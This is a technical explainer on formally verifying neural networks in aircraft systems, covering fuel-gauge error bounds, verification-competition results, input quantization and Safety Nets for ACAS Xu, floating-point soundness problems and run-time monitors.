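The complete run took 1.52 hours on five servers with 148 processor cores. Dividing the total time by the number of cells gives 0.731 seconds per cell, but the program ran on 14 threads at once, so a single cell probably took up to ten seconds.

Sidrane and colleagues assume that the noise follows a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so they cut it off at three standard deviations (3σ) for each of the 12 readings. A single reading stays within that limit 99.73 per cent of the time, and all 12 do so 0.9973¹² = 96.81 per cent of the time, so the proved bound covers at least that share of the error distribution. With limits of 2σ, it would cover only about 57 per cent.

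For an aircraft instrument, 96.81 per cent is low. If a gauge computes ten readings a second and the noise is independent each time, about one reading every three seconds falls outside the proof. Those readings need not be wrong, but nothing has been shown about them. Reducing the uncovered share to 10⁻⁹ would require limits of about 6.5σ, which would widen the error bound. It would also require some confidence that the noise follows a normal distribution that far out.

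The gauge did not perform very well. Its proved maximum error was 5 to 10 per cent in most cells and about 15 per cent in the worst. Sidrane and colleagues also took 63,000 uniform random samples for each range of fuel mass and found errors much smaller than these bounds.

Such a gap could arise because the straight-line enclosures made the bounds too high or because the samples missed the worst cases. To find out which, Sidrane and colleagues took the worst input that the solver had found in each cell and ran it through the original forward model and the network. The resulting errors were close to the proved bounds and further from the sampled ones, so the large errors were mostly real and random sampling had missed them. They attribute the misses to the number of state variables and the 12 dimensions of noise, since a large error may need many sensors to be off in particular directions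 at once. In a simpler test, in which a robot estimated its position from two noisy distances, sampling came close to the bound.

This is probably the best evidence in the subject that sampled verification can mislead on a realistic gauge, although we can learn little from it about narrow spikes. Sidrane and colleagues suggest retraining the network with more data from the conditions where it did worst. Their proof assumes that the fuel-height tables are correct, and it fixes the acceleration at 10 m/s² and the bending of the wings at halfway between empty and fully loaded. It therefore doesn't cover manoeuvres that change the acceleration. Letting such constants vary would add products to the model, and those take a lot of computation to enclose. Sidrane and colleagues also say that the method can't handle networks with more than about a million parameters.

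### Local stability in an Airbus surrogate

Many engineering networks have too many inputs for anyone to cover the whole domain. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes an Airbus research prototype that predicts stresses in an aircraft from the loads on it, for use in planning maintenance. The network is a surrogate, or substitute for a slower calculation, with 216 inputs, 81 outputs and two hidden layers of ReLU neurons. A single cell of a grid over 216 inputs would have 2²¹⁶ corners, or about 10⁶⁵.

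Airbus therefore checks a weaker property called local stability. It takes a test point, lets the inputs vary by up to 5 per cent, and asks whether every output stays within set limits around its original value. The check has three stages:

1. An attack climbs the slope of the network's output to look for a violation near the test point. If it finds one, the question is settled.
2. If the attack fails, CROWN calculates linear bounds. If they stay within the limits, the point is stable.
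3. A mixed-integer solver decides the points that are still open.

About 45 per cent of the 1,000 test points were not locally stable. The attacks found all of these, and few points were left for the exact solver, so the combination saved a lot of computing time. The proofs were still needed to confirm that the attacks had missed nothing, because a failed attack does not show that a point is stable.

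A prediction can be correct at an unstable point, because an accurate network has to change sharply wherever the true stress changes sharply with the loads. A network can also be stable and wrong, and Ducoffe's results include versions that became more stable but less accurate. For five problematic outputs, Airbus used the linear bounds to train separate networks, which lowered the attacks' success rate by 5 to 10 per cent compared with earlier models.

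Stability has the practical advantage of needing no reference function. However, it covers only small boxes around the test points. With one or two inputs, enough of these boxes could cover the whole domain, but with 216 inputs they leave almost all of it unexamined.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity is another property that needs no reference function. It means that the output never falls when a particular input rises, or never rises if that is the expected direction. For example, estimated braking distance should not get shorter when a condition that lengthens braking gets worse.

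An engineer can use a mixed-integer program to check whether a network is monotonic in one input. The program encodes two copies of the network, which receive the same inputs except that the chosen input is higher in the second copy. The solver then looks for the largest drop in output from the first copy to the second. If there is none, the network is monotonic in that input.

Requiring the property to hold everywhere may be too strict for a trained network. Researchers who studied a braking-distance network for avionics instead measured how much of the input space violates the property. Their algorithm calculates lower and upper limits on that share and brings them closer together with each iteration, so an engineer can stop when they are close enough. As with random tests, a small share does not by itself make the network safe.

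If a network is monotonic in every input, its highest and lowest outputs in a cell occur at two opposite corners, so the corner values bound the outputs between them, as they do in a table. In the spike example, suppose the true reading is 100x per cent, so it rises by one percentage point between neighbouring test points. A monotonic network that is right at both test points can't be wrong by more than one percentage point between them. The network with the spike would fail a monotonicity check, because its output falls steeply on the far side of the peak.

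### The remaining-useful-life estimator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace examined whether such proofs could help approve aircraft software. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their joint report of April 2023. The test case was a network that estimates a mechanical bearing's remaining life for maintenance crews on the ground. EASA concludes that formal methods can assess whether such a network is stable, robust and behaves as intended, but that the tools need further development to handle larger networks and more inputs.

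Collins Aerospace uses "robustness" to mean something slightly different from stability. Its slides (2023) describe robustness as the response to inputs near the boundary of the intended operating conditions, and compare these inputs with the abnormal ones that engineers already use to test ordinary software. The slides also list a commercial aim, to position the company as a technology leader in the field, so the project should perhaps not be read as an independent trial of the tools.

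Collins also supplied three networks for this task to the annual verification competition, along with the properties to check. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor measurements taken over time. The stability properties involve changing 2 to 16 inputs by 5 to 40 per cent. Other properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when inputs shift by 5 to 20 per cent. A third group sets value bounds, which require the estimated life to stay in a given range whenever the inputs are in given ranges.

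The first two groups apply only near chosen data points, and even in the widest stability question at least 384 inputs stay fixed. These two groups show that the tools can handle realistic aerospace networks, but a proof for the region around a data point covers far less than Zakrzewski's proof for a whole domain.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

The competition, VNN-COMP, gives the clearest picture of what current tools can do. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 questions in total. These are the results of the four highest-placed tools:

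| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Share of questions settled | Wrong answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |

The leading tools run on graphics processors and combine linear bounds with branch and bound. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

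The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, so size alone is no longer the obstacle it was for Sidrane and colleagues. But for the largest network, an image classifier, the tools only had to check small changes to a given picture, in some cases to a single pixel, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how large a region a tool can cover.

A few benchmarks are closer to the fuel gauge problem. One contains control networks with two to six inputs and up to about 4,000 parameters, and its properties cover every state in the domain. Another includes networks that replace a database index, a kind of look-up table, and the task is to check whether the prediction error stays within limits over whole intervals of the input. Zakrzewski's error bound is used for the same kind of check.

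The tools vary more in their support for smooth activations. α,β-CROWN handles hyperbolic tangents, logistic functions, sines and cosines, and PyRAT also handles logistic functions. Other entrants, such as Bright and nnenum, are built for ReLU networks. Most of the benchmarks also use ReLU, so high scores are weaker evidence that a tool will do well on a network like Zakrzewski's. But his networks are very small by comparison and have only one layer in which the bounds can loosen.

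A tool's wrong answers matter more to an aircraft engineer than its ranking. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they count a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed. Two benchmarks reduce this risk by including questions with known answers or deliberately hidden violations.

SobolBox, another entrant, shows how many unsound proofs can go unnoticed. It samples a network, searches for its highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if the ones it finds are within the limits. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox reported 204 such proofs, and the organisers counted only two wrong answers of any kind against it.

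## Making inputs discrete so that nothing lies between the tests

The grid method and the verification tools are both used to bound what a fixed network does between its test points. An engineer can instead prevent the network from ever receiving an input between those points. The aircraft's software rounds every input to a fixed grid before passing it to the network, and the engineer tests the network at every value on that grid.

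### Why testing becomes proof

If q(x) is the grid value nearest to x, the rounded network computes f(q(x)). There are only finitely many values of q(x), however many values x can take. Testing each one therefore covers every calculation the network will do in operation.

In the hidden-spike example, the 101 test points are 0.01 apart. If the software rounds x to the nearest hundredth, an input just below 0.505 becomes 0.50 and one just above it becomes 0.51. The spike is still in the network's formula, but the network never receives an input that falls within it.

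Rounding costs some accuracy, because the gauge now answers for q(x) when the true state is x. Its error has two parts:

f(q(x)) − φ(x) = [f(q(x)) − φ(q(x))] + [φ(q(x)) − φ(x)].

The tests give the first part exactly. The second part is the change in the right answer between x and its grid value, which is at most K_φ times the distance between them. So the engineer still needs a Lipschitz constant for the reference function, but not for the network.

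If the tank's contents rise steadily from 0 to 100 per cent as x goes from 0 to 1, rounding x to hundredths adds an error of up to 0.5 percentage points, half the allowance in the spike example. The reading also jumps by a whole point halfway between grid values, so ordinary noise can make the display flicker between 50 and 51 per cent when x stays near 0.505.

### A table too large for the aircraft

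Most work on this idea concerns ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes seven inputs: the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The horizontal part of the system issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A table holds a score for each advisory in each state, and the system picks the advisory with the best score.

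Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the grid reduces the table by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five scores each, but this still needs over 2 GB. They estimate that existing avionics could store less than 120 MB.

A network with about 600,000 parameters, trained to reproduce the scores, needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as looking up the table. It was therefore replaced with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each has about 11,000 parameters, so the total storage hardly changes. Only one network has to run for each state, which makes the system slightly faster than the table.

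The table software already rounds each state to the nearest grid point, whereas the networks use the unrounded state. Julian and colleagues think the resulting smoother behaviour explains why the networks sometimes do better than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table, a difference that may well be due to chance. Rounding the networks' inputs would remove this smoothness and any benefit it brings.

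### Testing every state

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) use input quantization, which puts a rounding step in front of a trained network. They argue that rounding is acceptable for the networks because it was acceptable for the table. Their rounding grid includes all the table's grid points, so the network gives the same outputs at those points as before.

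Jia and Rinard could not get the original training data, so they trained two networks on a table from an open-source version of the system. The networks cover one vertical-separation time and one previous advisory. That leaves 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings, and four speeds for each of the two aircraft, or 860,672 states. They compared the time to run all these states with the time ReluVal, a verification tool, took to check a single safety property.

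| Check | Small network (5 layers of 50 neurons) | Large network (7 layers of 100 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property, several cores | 0.622 seconds | 171 seconds |
| All 860,672 states, one core | 0.384 seconds | 0.866 seconds |

After one such run, an engineer can check any number of properties against the results. ReluVal's proof is stronger, though, because it covers the network without rounding.

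This kind of exhaustive testing, called enumeration, includes the effects of rounding errors if the engineer runs it on the aircraft's own software and processor. Many verification tools don't model a computer's rounded arithmetic accurately, so their proofs may not hold for the program that runs on the aircraft. Enumeration also works for any type of network, since it only requires running the network.

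Testing can still miss a state. Jia and Rinard report an even faster check, 0.002 seconds, on the 60 grid states inside the property's input range. But that range includes bearings down to −0.4 radians, and a bearing of −0.395 rounds to −0.471, which is outside it. Covering every grid state that an input in the range can round to would require testing 90 states. The full run takes less than a second, so there is little reason to use the smaller check.

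Enumeration also finds every state in which a network's advisory differs from the table's. The small network's advisory matched the table's in 96.87 per cent of states, leaving about 27,000 mismatches, and the large network's matched in 98.54 per cent, leaving about 12,600.

Averages like these can hide poor agreement on the states that call for a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 original networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the "clear of conflict" states, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of the states that call for a turn. Some of the mismatch may be due to different versions of the tables. The paper's tables have about 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the table that Julian and colleagues describe has 120 million in total.

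### Safety Nets

Once an engineer has a complete list of a network's mistakes, the software can store the right answer for each. At run time, the software looks up the rounded input in this list and runs the network only if the input isn't there. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced this combination, known as a Safety Net, in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They used verification tools to check whole boxes of the input domain and stored the boxes that failed. Their proof therefore covered continuous ranges of inputs, but only for one pair of speeds and one vertical-separation time.

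In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues instead run the networks at every grid state. They use two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid states per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid states in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
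| Disagreements | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The study doesn't state the number of disagreements, so the figures above are calculated from the percentages. They are consistent with the reported memory use, which works out to about 210 bytes per correction for HCAS and 280 for VCAS.

With the corrections, both systems match their tables at every grid state. A worse network would need a longer list of corrections, but the combined system would be just as correct. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of the European regulator's objectives by construction.

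They note that the guarantee covers only the grid points, and that rounding determines what happens between them. They also note that HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. They estimate that a similar grid over the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states per network instead of 53,792, so we can learn little about a production system from the memory figures.

The Safety Nets also take more memory than a plain list of advisories would. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a full ACAS X table of at least 4 GiB, but the HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller. Their final networks are trained only to pick an advisory, not to reproduce the scores, so they can be compared with a list of advisories in grid order. At one byte per state, that list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, while the Safety Nets take 4.76 and 222.83 MiB.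 Christensen and colleagues expect a more compact format to reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but the list would shrink to about 17 MiB if each advisory were stored in half a byte, which is enough to distinguish nine advisories. A Safety Net might still save memory on a larger table, but this study doesn't show that it would.

Once the inputs are discrete, a network may be unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues store the advisories in binary decision diagrams, which test the bits of the state one at a time and merge branches that lead to the same results. Each diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB, compared with 944 MB for the table it replaces, and gives the same advisory as the table in every grid state. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the scores. Without them, the system can't weigh up several intruders at once, and the Safety Nets that store only advisories have the same problem.

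### When the table itself is wrong

A network that matches a table exactly also reproduces any errors in it. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten safety properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the networks, and four failed in at least one table. It is unclear whether the tables or the properties are wrong.

Even a sensible advisory in every state doesn't guarantee a safe flight, because each turn changes the states that follow. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, rounded the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft and worked backwards from collisions to see whether a flight could lead to one. They usually found such a flight in less than a minute. The original networks also failed in these cases without the rounding. However, Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that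 flies straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof does not apply to the same networks without rounding.

### Could a fuel gauge use this?

A fuel gauge may not need extra rounding, because its sensor signals already reach the computer as digital numbers. A 12-bit signal has 4,096 (2¹²) possible values. Three such signals have about 69 billion (2³⁶) possible combinations, and six have about 4.7 × 10²¹ (2⁷²).

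Jia and Rinard's small network processed about 2.2 million states per second on one core. At that speed, testing every combination of three inputs would take about eight and a half hours, and six inputs would take 67 million years. With three inputs, an engineer could therefore test everything the network will receive, without losing any accuracy beyond what the digital sensors have lost. The test would also need 69 billion correct answers from the reference function, and computing them could take longer than running the network.

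Testing every input combination only works if nothing creates new values between the sensor and the network. If the software averages four samples of each signal first, each input gains about two bits. Three inputs then have 64 times as many combinations, and the test takes about 23 days.

Whether exhaustive testing is possible depends on the total number of input bits. On one core at this speed, 40 bits would take just under six days, and every further bit doubles the time. Testing six inputs of seven bits each would take about 23 days, but each input could take only 128 values. If the reference function changes by up to 100 percentage points per unit, as in the earlier examples, rounding alone could cause an error of 0.96 points, nearly the whole allowance of one point.

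Rounding the inputs works better for a network that outputs an advisory than for one that outputs a reading, such as fuel quantity. The correct advisory is the same over large regions of the input space, so rounding usually doesn't change it, except near the border between two regions, where a small shift can change a left turn into a right turn. The correct fuel quantity changes almost everywhere, so nearly every rounding adds a small error.

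A Safety Net for a reading would also need a different rule for storing corrections. A network will almost never match a table exactly, so the engineer would store a correction only where the error exceeds the allowance. This would remove the large errors but could add new jumps. If the network reads 0.9 points too high at one grid value and the software corrects it at the next, the reading changes by 0.9 points even though the amount of fuel has hardly changed.

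The engineer could avoid the jumps by treating the network's outputs at the grid points as a table. The software would run the network at every corner of the cell containing the input and interpolate between the results, instead of rounding the input. If the reference function is a table with the same inputs and grid, the network's interpolated output and the reference value are weighted averages of their corner values, with the same weights. The error inside the cell is then a weighted average of the errors at its corners, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

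For the five-input table with 20 grid points per axis, 3.2 million tests would then bound the error everywhere, without a Lipschitz constant or extra margin. Each reading would take 2⁵ = 32 runs of the network, or about 0.2 milliseconds even at the 6 microseconds per run that Sidrane and colleagues measured for their larger network.

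## From a proved bound to a reading that can be trusted

An error bound limits the difference between two formulas, the network f and the reference function φ. A pilot depends on the difference between the number on the display and the fuel in the tank. The two are related by

|display − fuel| ≤ |display − f| + |f − φ| + |φ − fuel|.

The proof covers only the middle term. The first term is the gap between what the aircraft's computer shows and what the formula gives, and the last is the error of the tank model. The pilot will see no spurious reading if all of the following are true:

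1. The reference model matches the real tank closely.
2. The aircraft's state stays inside the input domain.
3. Every sensor stays within the noise limits that the proof assumes.
4. The installed program computes f, apart from a small and known rounding error.
5. The three terms add up to no more than the allowed error, and the error doesn't jump about in a way that upsets other systems.

Zakrzewski names the first three himself as conditions of his guarantee for an estimator. The other two need as much care.

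### The model and the real tank

Suppose a fuel sensor sits slightly lower than the drawings show, so it reads 0.003 higher than the model predicts on a scale from 0 to 1. Zakrzewski handles this by widening the noise limits to cover the discrepancy. For the two-sensor gauge f₁ = 50z₁ + 50z₂, widening both limits from 0.005 to 0.008 raises the noise term from 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. If the allowed error is one percentage point, that leaves 0.2 points for all other sources of error.

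Zakrzewski's proof for estimators also compares the network with interpolated tables, not with the tank's actual geometry. With one input, straight-line interpolation is off by at most MΔ²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative and Δ is the spacing of the entries. If M is 400 and the table has 20 intervals, the bound is 0.125 points. He leaves out the interpolation error because the industry already accepts tables, but it still contributes to the difference between the model's estimate and the actual amount of fuel.

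Wider noise limits don't help if φ itself is wrong. If a gauge measures fuel height and assumes a density of 0.80 kilograms per litre, but the real density is 0.78, it overstates a full tank by 2.5 points, however well the network matches its model.

To check the model, engineers must compare it with a real aircraft, for example by pumping in known amounts of fuel at several attitudes. Durand and colleagues recommend validating any simulator through flight tests, and they suggest that their search for a network's failures can also pick the few conditions worth flying. These checks still leave gaps between test points, but the gaps are less worrying in a tank than in a network because geometry limits how fast the amount of fuel can change. Raising the fuel surface by a millimetre can't add more fuel than a millimetre-thick slice of the tank's widest cross-section.

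### Clipping

When an input falls outside the domain, the software can clip it to the nearest valid value. This is harmless when the input is only slightly outside. For example, if the scale ends at 1 and the noise can reach 0.005, a full tank may produce a reading of 1.004, and clipping it to 1 removes only noise.

A broken probe might send 3.7, and the software would clip that to 1 as well. The network then receives an ordinary input for a full tank, and the best evidence of the fault is lost. The remedy is for the software to record how much it clips and raise a failure flag whenever that amount is more than noise could cause.

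The aircraft may also actually be outside the domain, for example in a steeper bank than the designers allowed for. As with rounded inputs, the proof then covers the network's error at the clipped state, but not how much the right answer changes between that state and the actual one. If the right answer changes by up to 100 points per unit, a state 0.02 outside the domain can add up to 2 points of error. Engineers can enlarge the domain, which adds cells to verify, or flag the reading until the aircraft is back inside.

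### A probe that fails within its range

A failed probe can also send values that look normal. Suppose the tank is 60 per cent full and the first sensor of the gauge f₁ sticks at 0.2. The gauge shows 50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.6 = 40 per cent. Both sensor values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them. This isn't a spurious reading by the definition used here, because the input isn't valid, but the pilot still sees a wrong number.

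The remedy is to compare the sensors. Two healthy sensors, each within 0.005 of the true level, never differ by more than 0.01, so the software can flag any larger difference, such as the 0.4 here.

This check also limits the error a failed sensor can cause without being detected. If the second sensor is healthy and the two agree to within 0.01, the first is within 0.015 of the true level. The error of f₁ is then at most 50 × 0.015 + 50 × 0.005 = 1 point. The engineer can therefore use a wider noise limit in the error bound instead of allowing for an unlimited fault. The check is much less effective for the sensitive gauge f₂ = 600z₁ − 500z₂, whose error could still reach 6.5 points.

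With only two sensors, the software can detect that one has failed but not which. It also cannot detect a failure that affects both in the same way, such as one caused by a faulty shared power supply. For a gauge with nine pressure sensors, the equivalent check is whether any state of the tank could produce all nine readings within the noise limits, which is a much harder calculation to repeat several times a second.

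### Rounding can defeat an exact proof

The proofs described so far mostly treat numbers as exact. Computers usually store them in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits (24 in single precision and 53 in double precision) and rounds the result of almost every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives small examples. In double precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but in single precision it is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and is rounded to 2²⁴. The order of operations also matters. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

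Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find images that a network misclassified, although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. MIPVerify is a tool that encodes a network as a mixed-integer program and is meant to be exact. The property to prove was that no small change to an image alters its classification. Jia and Rinard dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just confirm the property, found the changed image that came closest to violating it, and then randomly altered that image's pixels by up to 0.0000002 at a time. They found misclassified images for several standard implementations of the same network, each of which rounds differently.

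This attack works only when the proof has almost no margin. A Lipschitz constant usually overstates the true slope, so the excess may absorb the rounding error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on three image classifiers, using certificates from a program that calculates with exact fractions. He found false certificates only for changes of 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in the image. He found none for ordinary test images at the distances people normally ask about, 0.14 to 0.3.

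He then deliberately altered the networks. In one, he added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and gave the output layer biases that cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this hardly changes the network's behaviour, and it doesn't change K, which doesn't depend on the biases. But single precision stores a number near one million only to the nearest sixteenth, so rounding removes much of the detail that decides the classification. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, and the program certified 9,549 of the 10,000. Murray showed that at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

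A larger K would not fix this. Rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed step however close the inputs are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's K and adds a separate limit on how far rounding can move the output anywhere in the region. For a gauge, this limit is the term |display − f|.

The extra term was small for five of his six main networks in single precision. On a standard set of handwritten digits, for example, the share of certified images fell from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent. On colour photographs, however, it fell from 46 to 19 per cent, though using measurements from a double-precision run of the network raised it to 33. In double precision the extra term did not lower the share, and in 16-bit half precision the method certified no images.

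Murray's theory doesn't yet cover tanh or the logistic function, because the computer rounds those too. For a small network, an engineer can add up the rounding errors by hand. Suppose a network has five inputs and 20 tanh neurons, the sizes of its output weights add up to 200 points, its output bias is 50, and the terms inside each neuron add up to at most 10 in size. Each single-precision operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. If the computer's tanh is accurate to within a few such errors, the worst-case total is about 0.001 points. Zakrzewski was therefore probably right not to expect much trouble from rounding in a network with moderate weights, but an engineer should do the calculation for the actual weights.

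### The installed program

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently on different computers. They added a neuron that calculates a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and used the result to switch the network between right and wrong answers. One such network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another network's answers depended on the order of additions. With the same software library on a graphics processor, it scored 0.11 per cent when it received images one at a time and 98.11 per cent in groups of ten.

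They tested eight verification tools, one of them in three different set-ups. Every tool missed the hidden behaviour in the networks that react to precision and failed on the hardest network that reacts to the order of operations, although that network did not misbehave on any computer they tried.

An aircraft manufacturer has no reason to sabotage its own gauge, and Murray's results suggest that ordinary networks rarely come close to this. The attacks matter more if the weights come from a supplier that the manufacturer has to check. In either case, Szász and colleagues say that a bound holds for the installed program if the program's order of operations, precision and rounding are fixed and the bound is calculated with the same ones. This makes an aircraft computer that runs one program in one order easier to verify than a graphics processor that may reorder the operations. The engineer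 should repeat the analysis if a new compiler changes the order.

Most tools don't do this. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its own calculations by rounding its lower limits down and its upper limits up. The ERAN tools also allow for rounding in the network, but they were among those that Szász and colleagues fooled. Szász and colleagues disagree with Murray about the CROWN family, saying that it handles rounding in its own calculations correctly, but they agree that its bounds may not hold for the installed program.

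Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of the problem. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, so additions are exact in any order unless the total gets too large for the format.

Durand and colleagues note that engineers may also change a network when they move it to an aircraft computer, by merging layers, removing connections or storing the weights with fewer digits. Half precision can change each weight by up to 0.05 per cent. For the 20-neuron network above, that could shift the output by about 1.1 points, more than the whole allowance. But the rounded network is still fixed, so the engineer can repeat the proof with the new weights. Durand and colleagues also accept such changes, because they calculate the final performance figures on the converted version.

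### Corrupted memory

A proof also assumes that the weights in memory are still the ones the engineer analysed. Radiation or a failing chip can flip a single stored bit. Many flips hardly matter, and others produce a result absurd enough for a simple range check to catch.

A flip can also create a hidden spike. Suppose a network happens to contain two neurons that cancel exactly:

10·tanh(2000x − 1009) − 10·tanh(2000x − 1009).

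In binary, 1009 is 1111110001 and 1011 is 1111110011, so one flipped bit in the second neuron changes its bias from −1009 to −1011. The pair then produces the spike of 15.2 points from the earlier example. Training is unlikely to produce such a pair, but the example shows that a single flipped bit can be enough to create a large spike.

One safeguard is to store some inputs with their correct outputs and have the aircraft's software periodically run the network on them. The 101 test points of the earlier example would be poor choices for catching this fault, because the spike changes the output at those points by at most 0.0000003 points. When the reading is near 50, single precision can't represent a difference that small, so the check would pass even if it compared every bit. It would be better to include, for each neuron, an input at which the neuron's sum is zero and its curve is steepest.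 For the first neuron, that input is x = 0.5045, where the error is almost 10 points.

A checksum, a short number calculated from all the stored weights, catches any single flipped bit. Durand and colleagues use a more elaborate kind, a hash, to detect changes in their training and test data. A checksum doesn't reveal a processor that multiplies wrongly, but running the stored inputs may. Neither check can detect a fault until it next runs. If the software checks every ten seconds and the gauge computes ten readings a second, up to 100 wrong readings can reach the display first.

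### How small the bound has to be

Even if everything else holds, a bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the allowed error is one point, of which noise takes up 0.5 points, the tank model 0.2 and rounding 0.001. The network's error without noise must then stay below about 0.3 points. If the grid method proves a limit of 0.45 and the largest error at any test point is 0.1, the true worst case is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.45. The network may meet the 0.3-point limit, but the engineer can't tell without a finer grid or an exact solver.

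A loose bound may still be good enough for another purpose. If a gauge can be wrong by up to three points, software that triggers a low-fuel warning when the gauge reads 13 per cent will always do so before the tank falls below 10. Some warnings will come early.

A small error can also cause trouble if it changes quickly. Suppose the reading is 0.9 points too high at one moment and 0.9 points too low a tenth of a second later. Both readings are within the allowance, but software that uses them to calculate fuel consumption would calculate a loss of 18 points per second. On a six-hour flight that empties the tank, the true average loss is about 0.005 points per second, so the software might report a serious leak.

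The bound on the error's slope limits part of this change. If the slope is at most 4 points per unit and the state moves by at most 0.05 units between readings, the error changes by no more than 0.2 points. But noise of up to 0.5 points in either direction can go from one extreme to the other between two readings, which adds as much as 1 point to the change, however smooth the network is.

### What monitors and other sensors add

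Checks that run during flight can cover conditions that no proof about the network covers:

| Check | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range check before clipping | Inputs outside the domain | A failed probe that stays in range |
| Comparison of similar sensors | Noise limits | A fault that the sensors share |
| Stored inputs and checksum | Changes to the installed program | Errors between two checks |
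| Coarse table alongside the network | Errors in the network or its installation | Sensor faults and smaller errors |
| Rate limiter | Sudden jumps | Slow errors |
| Independent measurement | The tank model and its sensors | Errors smaller than the two tolerances combined |

The coarse table needs only moderate accuracy. With five inputs and five grid points per axis, it has 3,125 entries. Suppose it is always within 4 points of the truth. A correct network reading is within 1 point, so the two can differ by at most 5, and the software flags any larger difference. An unflagged reading is then within 9 points of the truth. This guarantee is weak, but it doesn't depend on K, and the check would catch the spike of 15.2 points.

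Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance when the simpler system can take over. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a Collins Aerospace collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a backup planner each propose a way to avoid another aircraft. Separate software predicts the flight paths and decides which plan to follow. One of the demonstrations used an intentionally defective network. Cofer also lists monitors that detect inputs unlike the training data. These monitors are more useful for cameras than for a gauge whose valid inputs an engineer can write down.

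A rate limiter restricts how fast the displayed value can change. In the earlier example of a six-hour flight through the spike, a limit of 0.02 points per second, about four times the average fuel consumption, reduces the peak error from 15.2 points to about 1.6. But the display takes longer to recover, so the reading is out of limits for about 68 seconds instead of 53.

The limiter can itself create a spurious reading. If a leak drains 0.1 points per second, the tank loses 6 points in a minute, but the limiter lets the display fall by only 1.2. The proof applies to the network's output, not the limited value, so the software should raise a flag when the two differ by more than a set amount.

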